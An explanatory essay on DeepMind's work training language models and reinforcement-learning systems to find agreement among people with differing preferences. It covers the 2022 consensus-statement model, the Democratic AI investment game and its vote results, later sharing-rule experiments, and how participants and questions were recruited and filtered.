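# Language models that write consensus statements for groups with diverse preferences

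## Why a language model might write one statement for a divided group

A consensus statement is a short text written to win a particular group's agreement. A committee needs one before it can publish a position, and the two sides of a dispute need one before they can settle. A chair or mediator usually drafts it after hearing from everyone. In 2022, researchers at Google's DeepMind trained a language model to do the drafting. The model read what three to five people had each written about a political question and wrote a paragraph meant to be acceptable to all of them.

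*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) includes an example picked at random from the cases with three opinions and some disagreement. The question was "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" One participant was fine with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, cut further and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits everywhere, because fast driving pollutes more, burns more fuel, sheds rubber particles from tyres, kills more people and hardly shortens journeys. The third thought the limits were mostly right and liked the reduced ones near schools and parks. The model's statement, written as "we", was that current limits are appropriate, that they need stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and that people need more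 education about how speed affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

All three participants can find something of their own in the statement. But it gives the one who wanted lower speed limits a public information campaign, which nobody had proposed, and it no longer mentions a lower limit in built-up areas or road deaths. It is up to the participants to judge whether this is a fair trade, and the whole method depends on asking them.

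The case for using a language model rests mostly on the limits of existing ways to find agreement. In a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected residents debates an issue at length. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) notes that such assemblies are expensive, slow and limited in size, and that some voices are heard more than others. A poll reaches far more people, but according to a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, it covers only a few judgements and its results can depend on the wording. Online platforms such as Pol.is let participants vote on one another's short statements, but lose much of the reasoning behind them. A language model can take in whole paragraphs of reasoning and return a paragraph within seconds. It is less clear how much time this would save in practice.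 The essay's opening example is the American rule for allocating donor kidneys, which took 20 years of public consultation to rewrite, and faster drafting would presumably have saved only a little of that time.

### The single typical user

A language model is first trained to predict the next word. It is then usually taught to do what users want through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with using examples alone. Training by imitation penalizes a made-up fact as much as an unexpected synonym, and the model learns to copy bad examples along with good ones. To address this, the researchers showed people pairs of outputs, asked which was better, and trained on the answers.

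In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used this recipe to turn GPT-3, a general-purpose model, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Hired raters wrote good answers for part of a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the set. The raters then ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 by trial and error until its outputs got high scores from the reward model. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time.

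The reward model gives each output a single number. Write *r(x, y)* for the number it gives to output *y* in answer to prompt *x*. The model then puts the probability that a rater prefers one output to another at

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_2))}}$$

so that equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts *r* until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made.

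The reward model *r(x, y)* has no input for the rater, so it makes the same prediction for everyone who compares the same two outputs. When people choose differently, its best prediction falls somewhere between their choices. The fine-tuned model then learns to produce outputs that would please someone who resembles the average of all the raters. Bakker and colleagues call this person a single "generic" user, and they reject the underlying assumption that preferences are the same for everyone and do not change.

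Language models came to be trained for a generic user because of the calculations and budget involved, rather than because their developers believed such a user existed. OpenAI had about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, only one contractor judged most items, so the data could rarely show where others would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues report all this. They write that the average rater may be the wrong target where raters disagree, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group whose members' judgement perhaps ought to count for more, and that it is impossible to align one system with everybody's preferences at once.

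Treating raters as if they shared the same preferences was a tolerable simplification for training models to follow instructions, because people seem to want broadly similar things from a task like rewriting an email. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had. Reward models trained on four of five groups of raters predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

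Before participants wrote their opinions, Bakker and colleagues had them react to a position statement, which is the question restated as a claim ("We should lower the speed limit on roads"). Groups were divided in about half the rounds of the main evaluation, meaning that at least one member took the opposite side from the others. A reward model with no input representing the individual would have to treat those splits as noise. It would favour the same thing for every group, namely whatever the average British participant could put up with.

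The reward model reads the question, a statement and one person's written opinion, and predicts how much that person will agree with the statement. In the notation above, *r(x, y)* becomes *r(x, o, y)*, where *o* is the opinion, so the model can make different predictions for two people reading the same statement. It is trained on each participant's ratings of each statement, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

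Each statement then has one predicted rating per group member, and a formula from economics called a welfare function combines these ratings into one score. The choice of formula matters, at least in theory. Suppose five people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and would all rate another 5. The first scores higher if the formula takes the average (6 to 5), but the second scores higher if it counts only the lowest rating (5 to 2).

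The 2022 system addresses only half of the original complaint. It allows for differences between people but still treats each person's views as fixed, because a member writes an opinion once and every prediction about that member is based on it. The 2024 system loosens this somewhat by letting members criticise a draft before the final version.

### Consensus, summary and persuasion

The speed-limit paragraph looks like a summary, and Bakker and colleagues build on research into summarising, but a consensus statement has to pass a different test. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the original post to a reader who saw only the summary, and their raters scored it for coverage and accuracy, among other things. Anyone who has the source text can make that judgement. The speed-limit paragraph does rather badly on this test, since it leaves out road deaths and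 adds an education campaign that none of the opinions mention. It could still be an excellent consensus statement if the three participants would sign it. A sentence reporting that two people were mostly content with the present limits and one was not would be a decent summary, but it would give the group nothing to act on.

Only the people who wrote the opinions can therefore judge whether a consensus statement has their agreement, which is what matters most. The closest earlier work summarizes many reviews of a product or restaurant. Bakker and colleagues note that its developers ask third parties whether the summary makes sense given the reviews, and do not ask the reviewers themselves.

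The line between a consensus statement and a summary is not perfectly sharp. Tessler and colleagues, who call a consensus statement a "group statement", observe that it can lay out a range of views, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without sharing every view in it. A summary can therefore win agreement just by being fair. They asked participants whether they *personally* agreed, which makes this less likely but probably does not rule it out.

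A model that writes consensus statements looks for words that fit people's existing positions, rather than words that will persuade them to adopt a particular one. Bakker and colleagues stress that they did not train their model to hold an opinion or to argue for one. Michael Henry Tessler, an author of both papers on statement-writing, similarly said of the 2024 system, "It was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator" (quoted in a press article reposted by the blog Equality by Lot, *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"*, 2024).

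The model is trained to write statements that a group will agree with. Neither side of the speed-limit question earns a higher reward in advance, and a group of motorists and a group of cyclists should get different paragraphs. But a reader can agree with a paragraph because it expresses what they already thought or because it has just persuaded them, and the rating is the same in both cases. Bakker and colleagues list misuse for persuasion among the risks of their work. In the 2024 experiments, members' positions moved closer together during the process, which Tessler and colleagues count in its favour. Whether a statement matched its readers' views or changed them has to be measured, and can't be inferred from the developers' intentions.

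### Three papers and one task

The 2022 consensus model was the second of three related projects at DeepMind. In January of that year, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) described an AI trained to design a rule for sharing out money in an investment game, with the aim of winning the players' votes. That project also began from the problem that people in a society hold many views, so it is unclear whose preferences an AI should follow, and it used a majority vote to decide. The consensus paper followed in November and worked with written opinions instead of a game. On 18 October 2024, Tessler and colleagues published a paper in *Science* on the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts a statement for a group, takes criticisms and revises it. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate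 under ideal conditions will come to agree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes the 2022 system as a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Both used versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that the essay already calls dated. Lucy Campbell-Gillingham, Matthew Botvinick and Christopher Summerfield worked on all three projects, and several others worked on two.

The two statement-writing systems go through the task in nearly the same order:

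1. The members of a small group each write an opinion on the same question.
2. A fine-tuned language model reads the question and the opinions and drafts 16 candidates, from which the system will pick the statement it returns.
3. The reward model takes the members one at a time and predicts how far each would agree with each candidate.
4. A welfare function (in 2022) or a voting rule (in 2024) combines the predictions and picks the winner.
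5. In the 2024 system, members write criticisms of a winning statement and the model drafts again.
6. Members rate the statements they receive; in the 2024 system they do so both before and after the revision.

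## The Democratic AI study: a sharing rule chosen by majority vote

Democratic AI used much the same method as the statement-writing systems, but its output was a rule for dividing coins. The rule is easier to examine than a statement about speed limits, because what each person gains or loses under it is a number.

The journal version, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), came out in July, and a few of its figures differ from those in the January preprint.

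### The investment game

Groups of four people, recruited through crowdsourcing sites in the UK and the US, played online for real money. At the start of each round, one player, the "head", received 10 coins, and the other three, the "tails", each received the same amount, which was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. The head was chosen at random, and the roles stayed fixed for the whole session. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a public fund and kept the rest. The software multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule divided all of it among the four players.

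If the rule splits the fund equally, the players face what economists call a social dilemma. Each coin put in the fund becomes 1.6 coins, of which the contributor gets back a quarter, or 0.4. Suppose all four players start with 10 coins. If they all contribute everything, each ends the round with 16. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12. So each player does best by contributing nothing, but if everyone does that, they all stay at 10.

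Each group played ten rounds with an equal split, then ten under each of two rules, labelled "referee A" and "referee B" on screen. Each player then voted for one of the two rules. The software chose the rule for a last paid game of four rounds by a lottery weighted by the group's votes, not by majority. A rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance of being picked, so players had nothing to gain by voting against their real preference. The majority reported in the study is a majority of all votes cast across all groups.

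### Three rules and one worked round

Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three that people had already thought of. Write *c* for a player's contribution, *e* for that player's endowment (the coins received at the start of the round), *C* for the four contributions added together, and *y* for the payout from the fund. Then player *i* receives:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{strict egalitarian:}\quad & y_i = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1.6\,C\\
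\text{libertarian:}\quad & y_i = 1.6\,c_i\\
\text{liberal egalitarian:}\quad & y_i = \frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j} \times 1.6\,C
\end{aligned}
$$

The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone the same amount, whatever they put in. The libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution with interest, so in effect there is no public fund. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute. Someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 earns the same as someone who gives 10 out of 10, on the principle that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for their starting position.

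Suppose a group has endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and the head player contributes 5 coins while each tail player contributes both of theirs. Their 11 coins become a fund of 17.6. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player contributed. These fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5, so the head player gets 0.5/3.5 of the fund and each tail player gets 1/3.5.

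| Rule | Head's payout | Each tail's payout | Head ends the round with | Each tail ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The three tail players form a majority and do best under the liberal egalitarian rule, but the head player earns more by contributing nothing. If the tails contribute everything, the head ends up with 10 coins by contributing nothing, 7.5 by contributing 5, and 6.4 by contributing all 10. The head's first coin returns about 0.36 of a coin and the tenth about 0.86, so the head loses on every coin. If the head contributes nothing, the fund shrinks to 9.6 coins and each tail gets 3.2, the same as under the libertarian rule.

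Real players behaved roughly as this arithmetic suggests. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tail players quickly learned to contribute. The head player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the other three players were poorer. The preprint reported the same effect of inequality on the head player under the libertarian rule, but it is no longer significant in the journal version (P = 0.069).

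A good rule therefore has to keep the rich player in the game while giving the other three a reason to prefer it.

### Training a rule to win votes

Training a network directly on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They trained a small network to imitate people, using games played by about 4,000 pilot participants under various rules and endowments. Given everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts in each round, it predicted how many coins a particular player would contribute in the next.

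The simulated players also had to vote. In the pilot data, the best guide to a person's vote was relative payout, meaning payout divided by endowment. The probability that a simulated player votes for rule A over rule B is

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where *R* is that player's relative payout under each rule, added up over the game. An advantage of one point, which is one extra endowment's worth of payout, gives an 80% chance of a vote. The curve is the one in OpenAI's reward model, except that *R* depends on who is voting.

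The rule was a separate network that took in the current round's endowments and contributions and put out four shares of the fund. Koster and colleagues gave it no memory because they wanted a player's payout to depend only on the current round and wanted to be able to draw the finished rule as a simple map.

The researchers trained the rule by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method also used to train InstructGPT, with simulated votes as the score. For each of 10,000 updates, they simulated 512 games under the current version of the rule and 512 under a fixed rival, counted the simulated votes, and adjusted the network to win more of them. New human players then played under the trained rule, and the researchers used data from those games to improve the simulated players before repeating the process.

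The fixed rival was the liberal egalitarian rule. To choose it, the researchers combined the three traditional rules into a family with two parameters. One sets how much a player's own contribution counts compared with other people's, and the other sets whether contributions count in coins or as a fraction of endowment. In a tournament among the simulated voters, the liberal egalitarian rule beat every other member of the family, although it won only 53% of the vote against the libertarian rule.

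### The votes

The main experiment had 2,508 new participants. The AI-designed rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian. These totals are the same in the preprint and the journal. The preprint also breaks the votes down by endowment:

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rule trained on rational players |
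|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.1% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.6% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

The result against the liberal egalitarian rule is weaker than the headline claim. Koster and colleagues report that the AI-designed rule got 47.4% of the vote in the most unequal conditions, with no reliable difference between the two rules. That figure pools two rows of the preprint's table, and in the row for the most unequal group the AI-designed rule lost, with 162 of 372 votes. I'd be wary of calling this a real defeat, because the votes of four people who played the same game aren't independent. But the journal's P value of 0.897 isn't evidence against a defeat, because it comes from a one-tailed test of whether the AI-designed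 rule won. The overall total is also slightly inconsistent, since the text gives 951 of 1,744 votes but the rows of the preprint's table add up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8%.

In the bottom row, everyone starts with the same number of coins, so the libertarian and liberal egalitarian formulas give identical payouts. The 59.9% and 64.5% are therefore two measurements of the same contest, and combined they come to about 63%. It is a little surprising that the AI-designed rule won there, because no rule can do better than the libertarian one when players are fully informed and rational. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review by the same group, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) suggest that the network overpaid generous contributors, which presumably taught people sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

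The simulated voters got the direction of the result right more often than its size. They predicted a narrow win of 51% or 52% over the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, whereas the vote share among real people ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%.

Koster and colleagues tested whether the human data was needed by training a second rule on "rational" players, which adjusted their contributions to maximise their own coins but still voted by the formula taken from human data. Of 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. The rule trained on rational players paid out mainly to the tail players, and real head players soon stopped contributing under it, which left the whole group poorer. Under equal endowments the two rules did about equally well.

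The last comparison was between the AI-designed rule and human referees. The researchers recruited 61 people who had played before, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Each referee divided the fund by hand in groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The AI-designed rule won 63.3% of the votes according to the preprint and 62.4% according to the journal. To stop players from favouring a faster referee, the software delayed the AI's decisions, which took 40 seconds on average, compared with 33 for the humans.

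Human referees were reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they under-rewarded tail players who gave a large share of the little they had. But the referees had practised on three games, while the network had trained on millions. Koster and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment. That is reasonable, but it only makes the referees a decent benchmark for amateurs with little practice. Players also didn't know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues accept that players might have voted differently if they had known.

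### What the winning rule does

Because the network has no memory, its whole policy can be plotted on a two-dimensional map. One axis is the fraction of endowment that the head player contributes, the other is the fraction that the tails contribute, and the colour shows the head's share of the fund.

The map looks broadly liberal egalitarian, since payouts follow contributions relative to endowment. It differs mainly in giving almost nothing back to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment. In the worked round, the head player's contribution of 5 coins out of 10 would be close to that threshold. Neither of the two parameters in the researchers' family of rules could have produced such a cut-off. The preprint describes the effect as a strong incentive for the head and tail players to compete to contribute more, an incentive that the plain liberal egalitarian rule does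 not give the head player.

Players seem to have found the rule easy enough to follow. In a questionnaire after the vote, they rated it more transparent and predictable than the rule trained on rational players and, surprisingly, than an equal split. They had learned each rule only by playing under it, and the journal version notes that a verbal description might have changed how they behaved.

### Whose values the vote measured

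Koster and colleagues present the study as an approach to value alignment, the problem of building AI systems that behave as people want. They argue that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative, and that training on votes spares them from choosing the goal themselves.

This claim is partly right. The winning rule was not on the researchers' list, and they could not easily have guessed it. People voted for it after ten rounds under each alternative, with their own earnings at stake, which is better evidence of preference than a survey answer about fairness.

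However, the simulated voters used to train the network cared only about their own payout relative to their own endowment. Koster and colleagues found that the best predictor of a real player's vote, by a wide margin, was which referee the player expected to leave them better off, but judgements about fairness and cooperation also predicted votes. When the AI-designed rule competed against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, payouts and contributions did not fully explain players' preference for it. The rule is therefore aligned with something like informed self-interest, which in this setting happened to favour a fairly attractive compromise.

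The head player, who is always outnumbered three to one, seems to have been protected less by the vote than by having coins that the majority needed. The rule trained on rational players favoured the three poorer players, and it lost because the head player could hurt them by withdrawing 10 coins. A minority with nothing to withhold would have had only its votes, which would not have been enough to protect it.

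The journal version acknowledges that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, a problem known as the "tyranny of the majority". It says the problem is less acute here because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in realistic income distributions. The same is not true of many other things people vote about. The paper suggests adding terms that protect minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect them. That might well work, but somebody would then have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, and the votes were supposed to remove the need for such decisions.

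The researchers also made most of the choices that came before the vote:

- They designed the game, including the growth factor, the single rich player and the random allocation of wealth. Someone who thinks that real wealth mostly reflects effort could object that a lottery for endowments builds in a case for compensation.
- They made the equal split the default. Players saw it first, and later screens showed it as the "original" earnings that a referee then changed. In extra runs with a block of libertarian rounds added before the vote, players still preferred the AI-designed rule.
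- They picked the rivals. Players could choose A or B, and had no way to propose C.

The preprint treats the choice of rivals as a safeguard because it keeps humans in control of what the AI competes against. That seems right about safety, but it also means that winning the vote only shows a rule to be better than the alternatives a few researchers chose to include. In a press release from the University of Exeter (2022), Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, said that the method "ensures that humans remain 'in the loop'". Humans did remain in the loop, but the participants voted on the rules while the researchers chose the rivals.

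Published criticism has concentrated on the word "democratic". Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, call the approach essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. They compare it with three accounts of democracy. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, voters choose leaders, who then govern and make strategic decisions. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, organised groups put forward the interests of different parts of the public. For deliberative democrats such as Habermas, citizens exchange arguments, and their preferences may change as a result. A system that adds up fixed preferences leaves out all of this. Sætra and colleagues also worry that the label could make rule by experts look more legitimate, and that companies with the data and computing power would end up with the real control.

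People did prefer the rule, but this criticism shows that the vote can establish little beyond the game. The four players never talked, so none of them could persuade another or learn why another objected. Koster and colleagues had said from the start that they were not proposing "AI government", and that elected people should decide whether to adopt any policy designed this way. Tacchetti and colleagues later accepted that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", because it lacks deliberation, institutions and leadership. They hope that language technology will help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting.

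### Later experiments

The group's next experiments removed some of the researchers' choices. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) no longer used a hand-picked rival rule. As Tacchetti and colleagues describe it, the procedure begins with a random rule. People play two games under that rule, which turn out differently by chance, and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers train simulated players on those votes, then train a new rule to please the simulated players. A fresh group of people plays two games under the new rule, and the cycle repeats. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong ones that the researchers had devised.

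HCMD-zero also reduces a problem with simulated players. They can only imitate people who have played under existing rules, and training may produce a rule unlike any of those. HCMD-zero keeps this gap small by collecting new data at every step. But this gives participants more influence over the outcome, and Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people who know their play will train a rule might change how they play to sway it. They offer no guarantee against this.

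In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to maximise the total money that players took home, without considering votes. Four players draw on a shared pool of 200 units. Each round the rule hands out units, and players decide how much to return. Returned units grow by 40% before they re-enter the pool, which can never hold more than 200 and never recovers if it runs out.

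Two obvious sharing rules fail. If everyone gets an equal share regardless of behaviour, people stop returning anything and the pool collapses. Only 5% of these games reached the fortieth round with all four players still active. If shares depend on each player's last return, a player who returns nothing once never receives anything again. Sixty per cent of these games lasted to the end, but none did so with all four players still active.

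The AI-designed rule produced a surplus about 150% higher than the proportional rule's, with much less inequality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality, was just over 0.2 under the AI-designed rule and just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. When players returned nothing, the AI-designed rule cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to encourage them to return money again. It also shared more equally when the pool was full.

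That last habit was simple enough to copy by hand. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, an earlier preprint of the same work, describe a rule that mixes the equal and proportional shares, with the weight on the equal share set at

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{pool}}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. At 180 units the equal share gets about 10% of the weight, at 190 about 32%, and at 200 all of it. In a direct comparison, players earned as much under this formula as under the AI-designed rule, with less inequality. The researchers then retrained the network on the new data, and in the next experiment players earned more under it than under the formula, though with more inequality.

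Players still preferred the formula. They judged it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and said they would rather play again under it. So the rule trained to maximise players' total earnings did earn them more, but it was less popular. This gives some support to asking people directly, as the original study did. It is hard to know how much of the preference was about the rule itself, though, because the researchers had explained in advance how the hand-written rules worked, and the network's policy was difficult to explain.

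Other researchers have since applied the idea in simulation. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) places a trained planner in a large network of overlapping pools. It argues that studies in this field tend to judge learned policies by their performance without making the principles behind them clear. The experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether people would vote for the resulting policy.

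## Collecting questions, opinions and ratings

To train a system that writes consensus statements, the researchers needed questions that divide people, written opinions on those questions, and ratings of the statements from the people who wrote the opinions. In the investment game, by contrast, players only had to divide up coins and vote. The researchers filtered the questions before showing them to participants and filtered the raters afterwards. Both filters limit the conclusions we can draw from the results.

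### The questions

Bakker and colleagues first wrote 152 questions, mostly about current British policy and mostly in the form "Should we...?" or "Should the government...?" They gave Chinchilla ten of these at a time, picked at random, and had it write another. They kept each new question that was longer than 15 characters and contained the word "should", and stopped when they had 3,500.

The researchers then read all 3,500 questions and removed 578, which left 2,922. They removed questions that made no sense, needed technical vocabulary, rested on a false assumption, concerned a decision for another country, or were too specific or too broad for reasonable disagreement. They also removed questions that proposed violence or seemed likely to provoke extremist views or discriminatory attitudes, particularly about groups protected by characteristics such as race, religion, disability or sex.

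That is a sensible way to treat paid online participants, but it takes some of the most bitter disputes out of the test. Participants argued about taxes on sugary drinks and whether to renationalise the railways, so the study can't show whether the method would work on a dispute in which one side feels its standing as a group is at stake. Participants also had a button for reporting harmful content. They pressed it nine times, always by mistake, and the choice of questions is probably part of the reason there were no genuine reports.

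To test whether the system could handle unfamiliar subjects, the researchers grouped the questions by topic and kept 14 topics, containing 302 questions, out of training. They split the remaining questions into 2,320 for training and 300 for testing on familiar topics. To form the topics, they removed stock phrases such as "should the government", used software to turn each question into a list of 512 numbers representing its meaning, and clustered questions with similar lists. One cluster held 25 questions about food taxes. The main text reports 110 clusters and the appendix 125.

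The unfamiliar topics were less divisive. At least one member dissented from the rest of the group in 37.1% of rounds on them, compared with 50.6% on familiar topics. The groups on unfamiliar topics had four members instead of five, which probably explains part of the gap, since a smaller group is less likely to contain a dissenter.

### Opinions and ratings

The 2022 study had 3,211 participants from the UK, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, in 746 groups. 1,524 participants supplied training data and 1,687 took part in evaluations. The researchers paid them about £15 an hour. They recruited new people for every session to get as many different opinions as possible.

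Each session lasted 45 minutes to an hour and covered four questions. Participants had five minutes per question to write their own view and their reasons in 10 to 200 words. They were told not to look anything up, and they could not paste text into the text box. If someone ran out of time, the group went on without that person's opinion.

Participants then waited up to two minutes while the model wrote its statements. They saw the statements one at a time, with their own opinion above as a reminder, and rated each on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality. Quality meant how clear and coherent the statement was and how well it justified its position, whether or not the reader agreed with it. The quality ratings determined which statements were used as examples for fine-tuning. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that people may have used the quality scale to express agreement.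 They worry that confident or authoritative writers could then have more influence over the result.

After rating every statement once, participants rated them all again in a new order. In a training session with six statements per question, each participant gave 24 ratings per question, or nearly a hundred over the session. Some participants' attention very likely wandered.

### The reliability filter

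The repeat ratings were there to catch careless raters. The researchers calculated a weighted version of Cohen's kappa for each participant, a standard measure of consistency:

$$
\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average gap between first and second ratings}}{\text{average gap if the two sets were paired at random}}
$$

A person who gives identical ratings both times scores 1, and one who answers at random scores about 0. The researchers dropped everyone below 0.6, a conventional cut-off in psychology that also roughly separated two clusters of participants in early batches of data. The filter kept 1,028 of the 1,524 training participants (67%) and 1,164 of the 1,687 evaluation participants (69%).

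Bakker and colleagues call this threshold fairly lenient, but kappa depends on how widely a person's ratings are spread, so the threshold is harder for some people to meet than for others. Suppose two participants each change their rating by one point on a quarter of the statements and repeat it on the rest, for an average gap of 0.25. The first uses most of the scale, and pairing their ratings at random would give an average gap of 2 points, so kappa is 0.875. The second gives only fives and sixes, in equal numbers. Random pairing would give an average gap of 0.5, so kappa is 0.5 and the filter removes this person, even though both participants changed their ratings by the same amount.

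The filter therefore removes people who were clicking at random, which makes real differences between systems easier to see. It also removes some people who mildly agree with everything, which probably makes those differences look larger than they would among all participants.

The filter would also remove one or two members from a typical group of five. One of the study's measures is the rating of the group's least satisfied member, which can only rise or stay the same when people are removed. If the group scores exclude the dropped members, they may exclude some of the dissenters.

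### Recruitment for the 2024 study

Tessler and colleagues scaled up the same procedure for the Habermas Machine. They preregistered their exclusion criteria for every evaluation, which prevents thresholds from being chosen after the results are seen.

| | 2022 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written by hand | 152 | 175 |
| Questions generated | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Questions kept | 2,922 | about 5,500 |
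| Topics kept out of training | 14 | 12 |
| People supplying training data | 1,524 | 2,473 |
| People supplying evaluation data | 1,687 | 2,673 |
| Recruitment | crowdsourcing | crowdsourcing, plus a representative sample of 200 |

The crowdsourced participants were a convenience sample, meaning whoever was on the site and willing to take part. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, they matched the UK population reasonably well, except for having too few people over 65.

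The 200 participants came from the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects members for citizens' assemblies by lottery. It matched them to the population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region, and they met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Their nine questions covered topics including immigration, Brexit and the prison population, which are closer to the kind of dispute that the 2022 exclusions avoided. Their endorsement of the statements was about as high as that of the crowdsourced groups.

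That is decent evidence that the method doesn't depend on the habits of people who do paid online tasks. But it covers only 200 people, although one later account says it covers the whole study. The matched characteristics also leave out political opinion, which arguably matters most when testing whether a method can find agreement.

### Briefing people, and helping them to write

Anyone repeating the study would also have to decide what participants should know before they write. In 2022, participants wrote what they already thought. The 2023 online assembly skipped the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that the design set aside the substance of people's opinions to focus on combining them fairly.

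Other methods give participants more information. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly heard from a range of experts, and deliberative polls provide balanced briefing papers. The essay suggests that a language model could answer people's questions before they write, or help them test their assumptions. It also warns that such an assistant could steer them towards a predetermined conclusion, and that one-to-one coaching builds a rapport that makes manipulation easier. An experiment on drafting is cleaner without a briefing, since a badly balanced one would move everybody's opinions in the same direction. Leaving out the briefing would be hard to defend in an assembly meant to advise a government.

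Writing a paragraph in five minutes is also easier for some people than others. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes how institutional language excludes people. In one experiment he reports, between 92% and 96% of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying for readers such as migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. He suggests that language models could simplify such texts and turn personal stories into the structured arguments that official bodies take seriously.

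Help of this kind matters more here than in an ordinary meeting, because the reward model predicts a person's preferences only from what they have written. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write standard English. An assistant could give the reward model more information by asking clarifying questions. If it rewrote the answer instead, the result could be fluent but slightly wrong, and the reward model couldn't detect the error.

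### Who would take part

Everyone in the DeepMind experiments had already agreed to join, so the results don't cover people who would refuse. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The survey randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After reading about each task, people said how interested they would be in joining such a deliberation.

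Interest averaged 3.95 overall and was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task. This average effect is small, about 15% of a standard deviation. It was larger among people who thought AI risky and close to zero among those who saw large benefits in it. Respondents were especially hesitant about AI summarising, structuring and aggregating opinions, which is roughly what a consensus-writing system does. They minded AI fact-checking much less, although language models are arguably worse at it.

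The survey was hypothetical and covered one country. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that people might become more favourable to AI after using it, but argue that most people have to decide whether to join before they have tried it. If sceptics don't take part, everyone present can agree on a statement that misrepresents public opinion, even when the sample matches the population on age, income and education.

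However, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 test on the participation platform adhocracy+, in which an AI module that recommended other users' comments increased participation without reducing users' sense of autonomy. But the module did not write anything on users' behalf.

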